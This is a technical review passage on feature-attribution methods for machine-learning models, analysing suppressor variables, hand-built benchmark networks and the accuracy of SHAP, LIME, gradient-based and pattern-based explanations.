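Bilodeau and colleagues tried to show that the bad cases are not rare, using the family $f(x)=ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x=1$ the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models, given a baseline for which $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1. This is true if the baseline averages zero, but not for every baseline the statement allows. With $n=2$ and the single baseline value 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

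Their experiments are better evidence about ordinary networks, although they date from 2022. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the change hardly better than chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images all the methods were close to chance. This test favours methods that examine small changes, and the image tests scored pixels individually, so the results are weak evidence of whether a method can pick out the pattern in a signal.

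As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least $\epsilon$ as a feature moves over a range of length $\delta$, and suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit. Because of that limit, any such change must extend over part of the range. A random query lands in that part with probability of order $\epsilon/(L\delta)$, so the chance of missing the change falls geometrically with the number of queries. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in ten features with more than 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together.

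Nine evaluations of the model are enough to find what each slot in the running example does by itself, one on the original signal and one with each slot changed alone. Removing any one pulse from A lowers the output to 0, removing any one pulse from B leaves it at 1, and filling B4 raises it to 2. These outputs show the individual effects that the differing SHAP and LIME scores left ambiguous, but they would miss effects that appear only when two slots change together.

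*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a more recent preprint, considers rankings of features by their overall importance to a model when some features are strongly correlated. It shows that a ranking can't always reflect the model, stay the same after retraining with a different random seed, and have no ties. If two equally good training runs produce models that rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models unless it ties the two features. The preprint calls a ranking without ties "complete", which is unrelated to the completeness property that scores add up to the output. It also summarizes Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is mistaken, since SHAP has both.

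Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and recommend averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. Their result concerns importance across a dataset, so it doesn't directly apply to explanations of a single signal. But interchangeable features also cause difficulty in distractor tests with trained classifiers. If A1 and A2 are always full or empty together in the training data, a network can rely on either one and classify equally well. If the answer key requires credit for both, an explanation that describes the network correctly may then lose points.

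## What the mathematics predicts when the distractor overlaps the pattern

An overlapping distractor lies on top of the pattern, so an accurate model has to remove it. Consider two sensors. One records the class signal $y$ plus a drift $d$, and the other records only the drift:

$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

The drift is independent of the class, so $x_2$ on its own contains no information about $y$. The best linear model is nevertheless

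$$f(x)=x_1-x_2=y,$$

which gives $x_2$ a weight of −1. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, and the model gains a lot from it. If $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal odds and $d$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a classifier that reads only $x_1$ gets 84% of signals right. Subtracting $x_2$ raises that to 100%.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used this example to warn neuroscientists against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. Their distractor was something like a heartbeat that reaches both measurement channels. A surgeon who relied on large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. Suppressors can also be separated from the pattern in time. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may subtract the activity recorded just before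 the stimulus, which gives that interval a large weight even though the response hadn't begun.

The suppressor's weight can exceed the pattern's. If the second sensor picks up only half of the drift, the best model is $x_1-2x_2$, because the second reading must be doubled to cancel the drift. Haufe and colleagues built noisy data with a similar outcome. One channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the other had a chance-level correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination reached 0.92 and gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

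### The scores each method returns

The model's gradient is $(1,-1)$ everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns $(1,-1)$ at every noise level. Continuous LIME returns the same weights because it fits a linear model to one that is already linear. Correlating LIME's noise across the two sensors, as in real recordings, would not change this result, because regression estimates the effect of each feature with the other held fixed, and with $x_1$ fixed the output still falls as $x_2$ rises.

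SHAP with independent replacement follows the formula for linear models:

$$\phi_1=x_1-\mathbb E(x_1),\qquad \phi_2=-(d-\mathbb E(d)).$$

The suppressor's score is zero only when the drift equals its average. LIME gives the same scores here if it hides features by setting them to their means.

Conditional replacement looks more promising, because it fills in a hidden sensor with values that fit the visible one. Let $y$ and $d$ have mean zero. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing only $x_1$ gives a guess, $\mathbb E(y\mid x_1)$, and knowing both gives $y$ exactly. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join,

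$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12\bigl(y-\mathbb E(y\mid x_1)\bigr).$$

The suppressor gets half of the correction that it makes to the guess from $x_1$. If $y$ and $d$ are both normally distributed with equal variances, the best guess is $x_1/2$, and therefore

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(y-\frac{y+d}{2}\right)=\frac{y-d}{4}.$$

For a class that is either −1 or 1, the guess is $\tanh(x_1/\sigma_d^2)$ instead, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the drift. The table gives the scores for two signals of the positive class, with all variances equal to 1. The drift is mild in one signal and strong enough in the other to push $x_1$ down to −0.5, so the first sensor alone points to the wrong class.

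| Method | $x_1$, mild drift ($d=0.5$) | $x_2$, mild drift | $x_1$, strong drift ($d=-1.5$) | $x_2$, strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, continuous LIME | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, independent replacement | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP, conditional, normal $y$ | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| SHAP, conditional, $y=\pm1$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Under strong drift, both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a higher score than the sensor that contains the pattern. Independent replacement even gives the pattern's sensor a negative score, which is arithmetically correct because $x_1$ is below its average and the model would have classified the signal as negative without the subtraction. Averaged over all positive signals in the last row, the suppressor gets about 0.22 of an output of 1.

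*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives such formulas for a wider family of data, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best model's weight on $x_2$ is then $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times its weight on $x_1$, so the model uses the suppressor whenever $c$ is nonzero. The two-sensor example is the extreme case with $c=1$ and $s_1=s_2$.

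### Multiplying the weights by the data covariance

Haufe and colleagues (2013) distinguish backward models, which compute the signal from the measurements as a classifier does, from forward models, which describe how the signal produces the measurements. A forward model's coefficients form an activation pattern, which gives the strength of the signal in each channel. In the example, the forward model is $x=(1,0)\,y+(1,1)\,d$, so the activation pattern is $(1,0)$.

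To get from the weights $W$ to the activation patterns $A$, Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance of the data. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives the full formula,

$$A=\Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the measurements and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ the covariance of the model's outputs. With the two sensors,

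$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_y^2+\sigma_d^2&\sigma_d^2\\ \sigma_d^2&\sigma_d^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_y^2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is $y$, with variance $\sigma_y^2$, and dividing by it leaves $(1,0)$. The result holds for any strength of drift.

For a model with one output, the correction amounts to $a_i=\operatorname{cov}(x_i,f(x))/\operatorname{var}(f(x))$. This closely resembles $\operatorname{cov}(f(a),a_i)/\sigma^2$, the score that SmoothGrad and continuous LIME share, but the variation comes from a different source. SmoothGrad adds artificial noise to each sensor separately, so $x_2$ can rise on its own, which lowers the output. The correction uses the variation in real recordings, where the drift raises both readings together and the output doesn't change.

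The activation pattern can also mislead, because it can give its highest value to a sensor that the model ignores. Suppose we add a third sensor that records $2y$, and the model gives it no weight. Its covariance with the output is $2\sigma_y^2$, so the activation pattern becomes $(1,0,2)$. The pattern shows where the signal can be found, which is easy to confuse with what the model computed. The speech-synthesis paper used the formula to determine which areas of the cortex contributed to a classifier's decisions, which, read literally, is a question about the classifier.

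### From linear models to neural networks

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) argued in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that an explanation method for deep networks should at least work on a linear model, the simplest network. Their test case is the two-sensor example. To recover $y$, the weights must cancel the distractor and return 1 for a unit of signal. In two dimensions, cancelling the distractor fixes the direction of the weight vector, so the signal determines only its length and sign. When the distractor changes direction, the weight vector therefore changes direction too, even if the signal stays the same. They list SmoothGrad among the published methods that fail to recover the signal.

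Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't solve the problem. For the mildly drifting signal, it gives scores of $1.5$ and $-0.5$. The drift has added $0.5$ to one score and subtracted $0.5$ from the other. These changes cancel when the scores are summed, but both still appear in the map shown to the user.

Does a deep network contain distractors of this kind at all? If the noise in each input were independent and equally strong, there would be nothing to subtract, and the weights would tend to point along the signal. To find out which situation applies, Kindermans and colleagues treated every neuron as a small linear model with output $h=w^\top x$. A signal estimator $S(x)$ proposes which part of the neuron's input is signal, and they measured its quality by

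$$\rho(S)=1-\max_v\operatorname{corr}\bigl(w^\top x,\;v^\top(x-S(x))\bigr).$$

If an estimator $S$ is good, no linear formula can reconstruct the neuron's output from the remainder $x-S(x)$. In VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the weight direction did reasonably well by this measure in the first layer but hardly better than a random direction in higher layers. Directions learned from the data did much better in all layers.

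For a linear neuron the optimal direction is the activation pattern, $a=\operatorname{cov}(x,h)/\operatorname{var}(h)$. Most neurons in such networks, however, pass on only positive outputs, so the weights only have to cancel distractors in inputs that activate the neuron. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated a separate direction for those inputs,

$$a_+=\frac{\mathbb E_+[xh]-\mathbb E_+[x]\,\mathbb E[h]}{w^\top\bigl(\mathbb E_+[xh]-\mathbb E_+[x]\,\mathbb E[h]\bigr)},$$

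where $\mathbb E_+$ averages over inputs with $h>0$. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass for computing a gradient but replaces each weight vector with $a_+$, producing an estimate of the signal in the input. PatternAttribution uses the products $w_i\,a_{+,i}$ instead, producing contributions to the output. In the linear case with three sensors, multiplying $(1,-1,0)$ by $(1,0,2)$ gives $(1,0,0)$. The suppressor drops out because it has no signal, and the unused sensor drops out because it has no weight.

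The evidence that this holds for whole networks is weaker. The learned estimators optimise the quality measure $\rho$, so their high scores on it are not surprising, even on held-out images. A separate test replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and tracked how fast the classifier lost confidence. Confidence fell fastest with PatternAttribution using $a_+$, by a large margin. But the plain linear version, which solves the two-sensor example exactly, did worse than the version based on the weights and better only than random order. Because the full explanation combines thousands of neuron-by-neuron estimates, a pixel unrelated to the class is not guaranteed a score of zero.

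### A required property and a list of methods that lack it

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn the argument into a charge against the field. Popular methods, they claim, systematically give importance to features that are independent of what the model predicts, because nobody defined the problem that the methods were supposed to solve. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which holds methods to the data-based definition of importance from Wilming and colleagues:

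$$e_j\text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\;x_j\not\perp y,$$

where $e_j$ is the score of feature $x_j$ and $\not\perp$ stands for a statistical association. The implication runs in one direction only. A method that scores every feature zero would pass, and Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient.

Their list of eleven methods that score suppressors includes the gradient, LIME and the two versions of SHAP. SmoothGrad is not on the list, but on a linear model it is identical to the gradient. The table shows how the other seven on the list treat $x_2$ in the two-sensor example. For methods that explain a single input, it uses the mildly drifting signal.

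| Method | What it measures | Result for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | weight times distance from a baseline, here zero | −0.5 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition | output passed back through the layers in shares | −0.5 with the basic rule |
| Counterfactual explanation | smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | raise $x_2$ by 0.5, lower $x_1$ by 0.5 |
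| Partial dependence plot | average output as one feature varies | falls by 1 per unit |
| Permutation importance | loss of accuracy after shuffling one feature | 100% to 76% |
| Pixel flipping | loss of accuracy after removing one feature | 100% to 84% |
| Shapley value of the variance explained | gain in fit, with a linear model refitted to each subset | a quarter of the total |

As Haufe and colleagues note, the entry for Shapley values depends on which quantity is divided among the features. Their argument relies mainly on derivations by Wilming and colleagues, which contain errors in two formulas. The Integrated Gradients formula is quadratic in the input although the model is linear, and the activation pattern formula omits the signal's variance. Neither error affects the conclusion about the suppressor.

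The word "systematically" is fair for linear models with correlated noise, but how much the effect matters on ordinary data is less certain. The 2026 paper says that suppressors are widespread, and suggests lighting and weather as examples in photographs. In 2021 Wilming and colleagues were more cautious. They thought the practical effect was hard to estimate and likely to differ considerably between applications, and recommended simulations with realistic data from the field in question. Experiments with trained image classifiers, including tests of PatternLocal, have since measured the effect. PatternLocal extends the activation pattern to local explanations of non-linear models.

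Methods that give the suppressor exactly zero importance, such as the activation pattern, relate each feature to the output or the target separately. They therefore miss interactions, such as when the class depends on whether exactly one of two pulses is present.

Looking at features jointly brings the suppressors back. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

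$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. With their settings (15% of patients are diabetic and the noise has a standard deviation of 10), a reading of 130 implies a 97% probability of diabetes if the intake was 30, but only 21% if it was 60. The larger breakfast explains the high reading away. Shapley values computed from the true probabilities, with no trained model involved, therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. A reader could take this to mean that eating carbohydrates protects against the disease.

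Their remedy, cc-Shapley, treats the other features, such as the glucose level, as set by intervention rather than observed. A glucose level set from outside carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so the breakfast scores zero. Knowing the breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, but that gain is credited to the glucose level. For the two sensors, with $x_2$ taken to be the drift itself and $y$ normally distributed, cc-Shapley keeps the 0.875 for $x_1$ under mild drift and removes the 0.125 for $x_2$, so the scores no longer add up to the output. The method also requires the causal graph of the data and two fitted models for every feature and subset. Martin and Haufe don't apply it to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

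### Faithful to the model or to the data

The obvious objection is that the model does use $x_2$. Its weight is −1, and without it the accuracy falls to 84%, so an explanation that scored $x_2$ zero would hide a feature on which the predictions depend. Relying on correlations in the data can also give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. For the model $f(x)=x_1$, SHAP with conditional replacement gives $x_2$ a score of $d/2$ because it is correlated with $x_1$, while independent replacement correctly gives it zero. Janzing and colleagues, in a 2020 paper that Wilming and colleagues discuss, defended independent replacement by arguing that ordinary conditional expectations are flawed for this purpose.

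Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses, and that a list of these features is useful to a developer who wants to prune unneeded inputs. But they argue that most users want something else. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they imagined a doctor who sees sneezing and headache highlighted as reasons for a diagnosis of flu and decides whether to trust it. The doctor compares the highlighted symptoms with what is known about flu, which makes sense only if a highlighted symptom ought to be associated with flu. A correct model that subtracts a suppressor would therefore look wrong to the doctor. Haufe and colleagues support their claim about users with examples, not with a study of what people conclude from a suppressor's score. The claim is still plausible, since most examples used to promote these methods are similar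 to the doctor's case.

They also question what "using a feature" means. If the drift grows, both readings rise and the output stays the same, so the model is insensitive to the drift. But the output changes if someone edits only the second sensor's reading. LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP with independent replacement all make this second kind of change, which never occurs in the recordings. Deletion tests of faithfulness make it too, so they will always favour a method that assigns importance to the suppressor and can't settle the dispute.

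Each criterion suits different work. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails needs a score faithful to the model, because a reading stuck at zero would no longer cancel the drift. A neuroscientist looking for the source of a signal, or a researcher looking for genes linked to a disease, needs at least the statistical association property. An auditor checking a hiring model for discrimination needs both kinds of information, because a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may mean either that the model exploits the attribute or that it subtracts the attribute's influence from another feature.

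Neither criterion is enough for someone who wants to change the outcome, because that requires knowing what causes it. The counterfactual in the table moves the model to its decision boundary by altering both sensors, but no adjustment to a sensor changes $y$, just as treating a symptom need not cure the disease.

The result of a distractor test depends on which features count as correct. SmoothGrad's scores of 1 and −1 give a mass accuracy, computed on absolute values, of 0.5 if only $x_1$ counts as correct and 1 if every feature the model uses counts.

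## Tests on models built by hand, and on LIME's settings

The calculations above assume that the model's rule is known. With a trained network, the experimenter usually knows only how the data were made. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, showed that the network's rule can't always be inferred from this. They trained a classifier on two images, one for each class. Each image had a large object in the centre and another at the edge, both rectangular in one class and both round in the other. The classifier reached 100% accuracy, but it had learned to ignore the centre. It still got both images right when given the edge objects alone, but only one of the two when given the central objects alone, which is no better than guessing.

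Two training images are an extreme case, and more varied data would leave fewer shortcuts. But high accuracy still can't show which of several sufficient features a network uses. Designers who set every weight themselves know which features the model uses, but they have to decide which of those deserve credit for a particular output. Several of the tests below depend on that decision.

### Networks that look for subsequences

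Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four small networks that classify strings of symbols. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a string one symbol at a time and stores what it needs in memory cells. At each step $t$ the cells $c$ and the outputs $h$ change as follows:

$$c^{(t)}=f^{(t)}\odot c^{(t-1)}+i^{(t)}\odot g^{(t)},\qquad h^{(t)}=o^{(t)}\odot\tanh(c^{(t)}).$$

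The new content is $g$. The gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much the network keeps, writes and reads out. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

One network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It needs a single cell, which goes up by a fixed amount at each a and down by the same amount at each b. Another reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next, using its cells as a stack. The remaining two use different methods to decide whether a string contains at least one of the subsequences ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other symbols in between.

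The string aacb is a positive example because either a can pair with the final b. The c pairs with nothing, since it would need a b or d before it, or a d after it. It is therefore half of three patterns and acts as a near-complete distractor. Hao's answer key gives nonzero scores only to symbols that belong to a completed subsequence, in this case both a's and the b.

The first of the two networks works by counting. Four cells count the a's, b's, c's and d's seen so far, and three more count the b's, c's and d's that complete a target with an earlier symbol. Each count adds $v=\tanh(0.7)\approx0.604$. After aacb the seven cells hold

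$$v\,(2,\,1,\,1,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,0).$$

The fifth cell increased at the final b because the gate in front of it opens once the network has processed an a. The score for "true" is the sum of $\tanh$ over the last three cells. Here it is 0.540, which is higher than the fixed score of 0.270 for "false".

Hao tested occlusion, saliency (the plain gradient), gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation on these networks. Occlusion hides one symbol at a time by setting its input to zero. Hao did not test LIME, SHAP or SmoothGrad, but the published weights are enough to work out what LIME and SHAP would return. The table gives these results for the counting network, calculated for this report. LIME is the unweighted version used earlier, and both LIME and SHAP hide symbols by zeroing them.

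| Method | a | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Gradient, summed over possible symbols | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SHAP | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.36 |
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.40 |

Occlusion gives the a's scores near zero because when one is hidden, the other can take its place. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing one symbol, but they miss two of the three symbols in the key. SHAP and LIME also hide both a's together, so they give all three symbols credit and leave the distractor at zero.

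The gradient gives the distractor a higher score than either a. Hao's saliency score for a position adds up the slopes for all four symbols that could stand there. At the third position the slope for c is zero, but the slope for b is 0.50, since a b there would also complete ab. The score therefore reflects a symbol that isn't at that position. Scores also tend to grow towards the end of the string, where more subsequences are half-finished, as Hao's saliency maps showed. SmoothGrad averages the same kind of slope.

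The second network simulates a finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a few states and moves to the next state when it reads a symbol. At each step, the network clears everything from its memory except the current state and the latest symbol. For strings with a positive answer, saliency, gradient × input and relevance propagation gave a nonzero score only to the last symbol, regardless of how the subsequence arose.

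Occlusion failed because zeroing a symbol empties the network's memory, so the network starts over. If c is hidden in aacb, the network loses both a's, processes only the b and outputs "false". Occlusion therefore gives equal credit to the second a, the c and the b, and none to the first a. SHAP with zeroed symbols would also split the score equally among the last three symbols. Deleting c and closing the gap leaves aab, which the network classifies correctly, so the distractor's credit comes from the way the explainer hides symbols.

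To compare the methods numerically, Hao took 100 random positive strings, removed the highest-scoring symbol from each, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no target subsequence was left. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
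| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Both networks give the same answer for every string, yet Integrated Gradients is close to the optimum on one and close to random on the other. In theory, the method depends only on the function a network computes, not on its internal design. The two functions agree on whole symbols but differ on the fractional symbols along the path where Integrated Gradients adds up slopes. The same thing happened with the smooth threshold earlier, where training on full and empty slots barely constrained the slopes in between.

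Hao found this sensitivity even within one design. Raising the constant inside $\tanh$ from 8 to 16 and 64 changed the size of a count by less than 0.001, but visibly changed the Integrated Gradients maps for the string accb. The gradient × input maps were already blank at 8. Hao describes all the versions as identical classifiers, which isn't quite right for the lowest constant, 0.6, where the gate stays mostly shut after a single a and the reported "true" score of 0.151 is below the "false" score of about 0.245. This doesn't affect the comparison between 8, 16 and 64.

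In the a-versus-b task, saliency returned zero for every string because the slopes for the two symbols cancel when added. In the bracket network, all the gradient methods returned zero because the network's cells were saturated. Hao concluded that only the results of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the a-versus-b task fully matched expectations.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

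Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to images and reported tests of LIME and a version of SHAP, but not of SmoothGrad. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background, and the class is the colour with the most pixels. Within a patch, each pixel takes the patch's colour or the background colour with equal probability.

The network begins with a circuit that recognises one exact colour. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A few of them can form a detector $I_N(x)$ that equals 1 when the whole number $x$ is $N$ and 0 when it is anything else. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, combine into

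$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\bigr),$$

which is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matches for each colour. The answer key gives +1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other three colours, because they lower the winner's probability, and 0 to the background.

Real networks often respond unpredictably to inputs unlike their training data. To imitate this, the designers added channels that respond to any colour outside the expected set and feed into the counts through random connections. For example, an explainer that replaces a pixel with black activates these channels, because the true background is a slightly lighter grey.

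LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into super-pixels. The designers compared three segmentation programs and called a method unfaithful if its $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, fell below a threshold. LIME failed at a threshold of 0.5 with Felzenszwalb, passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6 with Quickshift, and passed at both with SAM, a large neural network trained to outline objects.

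These thresholds are harder to reach than they look, because LIME gives every pixel in a super-pixel the same score and about half of the pixels in each patch are background. Even if the segments match the patches exactly and every patch gets a score of the same size, precision is only about 0.5. With perfect recall, $F_1$ is then $2(0.5)(1)/(1.5)\approx0.67$. Better segmentation can bring LIME up to this limit, but exceeding it would require segments finer than the patches. SAM also requires running a second network, and it helps only when the features that matter coincide with visible objects.

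The SHAP test used DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences from a reference image back through the layers. DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels well enough to pass at 0.5 when the test ignored signs, but it failed when the test graded positive and negative contributions separately. Zhang and colleagues concluded that DeepSHAP is unreliable for telling whether a contribution is positive or negative.

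The evidence for that conclusion is mixed, because DeepSHAP used black as its reference and black triggers the unpredictable channels. Integrated Gradients failed with the same black reference and passed with the correct grey one, but DeepSHAP wasn't tested with grey. In a simpler task, where the background really was black and the network counted white pixels, DeepSHAP reached almost perfect precision and recall. The wrong reference may therefore explain at least part of the failure, although the simpler task had no negative contributions and so couldn't show whether DeepSHAP gets signs right.

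The same network was also used to check deletion tests, which remove pixels in order of their scores, and insertion tests, which restore them. In the simpler white-pixel task, their rankings of the methods correlated with the true ranking at 0.94 or higher. In the colour task with unpredictable channels, the correlation fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. With the unpredictable behaviour removed, the values were 0.61 and 0.42. Only eight methods were ranked, and the last two comparisons used different versions of the answer key, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the low values are further evidence against treating deletion tests as a neutral way to compare methods.

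### Unit tests for single behaviours

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests explainers the way unit tests check software, one small behaviour at a time. The package pairs artificial datasets with hand-built networks that each show one behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another, and provides trained networks for comparison. The published tests covered LIME, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which estimates SHAP scores by adding features in random orders. They did not cover SmoothGrad.

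On a plain weighted sum, every method was accurate, with a mean squared error of at most 0.006. Their accuracy differed on the other tests. In the conflict test, a switch cancels a continuous feature's contribution, and in the interaction test, a switch changes the feature's weight. The third test below is a logical AND of ten inputs. Each pair of numbers gives the error on the hand-built network, then on the trained one.

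| Method | Conflict | Interaction | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.064 / 0.072 |
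| LIME, Lasso | 0.092 / 0.113 | 0.090 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.076 |

Some of these errors come from how the answer key assigns credit. Suppose a feature would contribute 1 but its switch cancels it, making the output 0. The key removes the switch first and then the feature, so it assigns +1 to the feature and −1 to the switch. SHAP averages over both orders of removal and assigns +½ and −½. Gradient methods assign 0 to both, because the cancellation pushes the hidden unit into its flat region. The squared error for each feature is therefore 1 for gradient methods and ¼ for SHAP. If the gradient methods' error of 0.175 comes entirely from such pairs, exact Shapley values would have an error of about 0.044. Most of the 0.055 error for Shapley value sampling would then come from dividing credit differently from the key, and little from estimation error.

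The interaction test has a similar quirk. Suppose the feature is 1, and its weight is 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on. With the switch on, the output is 3, and the answer key assigns all of it to the feature. SHAP assigns 2 to the feature and 1 to the switch. Giving the switch some credit is reasonable, since turning it off would lower the output from 3 to 1.

KernelSHAP should return the same Shapley values as the sampling method, yet its errors are more than eight times as large in the conflict test and about 35 times as large in the AND test. Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulties of KernelSHAP and LIME to fitting a linear model to non-linear behaviour. This explanation is reasonable for LIME but not for KernelSHAP, whose weights are chosen so that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values even for a non-linear model, provided that the regression covers all subsets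 of features. If KernelSHAP and the sampling method used the same replacement values, the gap must come from estimation, most likely from too few altered copies. In that case, a user who saw only the KernelSHAP result could blame Shapley values for errors caused by a software setting.

One test in the package checks whether attribution methods can find a single decisive word in a long prompt. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to reply with a fixed symbol whenever the prompt contained a rare trigger word. The model's weights are trained, so the rule is known only from its behaviour. On the version that followed the rule most reliably, removing one token at a time scored 1.000 on the package's measure of how much attribution falls on the trigger. Shapley value sampling scored 0.669, LIME 0.367 and KernelSHAP 0.135. Removing one word at a time is ideal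 when a single word determines the output, and estimating many joint effects mostly adds noise. Shapley value sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods, so it was tested on 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

### Models that are sums of separate effects

An answer key that has to split an interaction between two features will always favour some methods. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoided splitting it. Their models are sums of effects, each depending on a few features:

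$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}).$$

In $x_1+e^{x_4}+\log(x_1x_4)+x_4/x_1$, for example, the output cannot be divided uniquely between $x_1$ and $x_4$ because two of the terms contain both. The test therefore adds the explainer's scores for $x_1$ and $x_4$ and compares the total with the sum of all four terms. A matching procedure finds the smallest groups that allow such a comparison.

The explainers were LIME, SHAP, SHAPR (a version of SHAP with conditional replacement), PDP (based on partial dependence plots) and MAPLE (another local surrogate). SmoothGrad was again not included. Across 2,000 generated models, errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best throughout. LIME failed to return any explanation for many of the harder models, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added.

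The researchers then fitted additive models to real data on house prices, criminal reoffending and credit risk, and to small images of handwritten digits. The models were GAMs (generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves) and neural networks with the same additive structure. The table gives the cosine distance between the explanation and the correct contributions, which is 0 when both point in the same direction.

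| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending, GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | not run |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | not run |
| Credit risk, GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | not run |
| Credit risk, neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | not run |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

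SHAP is almost guaranteed to succeed in this test. It scores each part of a sum separately, so when features are replaced independently, the scores within a matched group must add up to that group's contribution minus its average. The researchers add the average back before comparing. Exact SHAP would therefore have no error, whatever happens inside a group, and the remaining errors come from the program's estimates of Shapley values. The experiment is still a useful check on those estimates, which evidently become harder to make as the number of features and interactions grows.

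The comparison is harder for LIME because its coefficient is a slope, which the researchers multiply by the feature's value to get a contribution. For the effect $x^2$ at $x=3$, the slope is 6, so the product is 18, twice the actual contribution of 9. Continuous LIME would return exactly this correct slope at any noise level, with the rest of the fit going into the intercept. Treating the slope times the feature's value as a contribution could therefore explain some of LIME's large errors on curved models.

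Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP, since SHAPR accounts for correlations between features. But the result is expected with this answer key, which contains only what the model computes, because SHAPR's conditional replacement can credit features that the model ignores.

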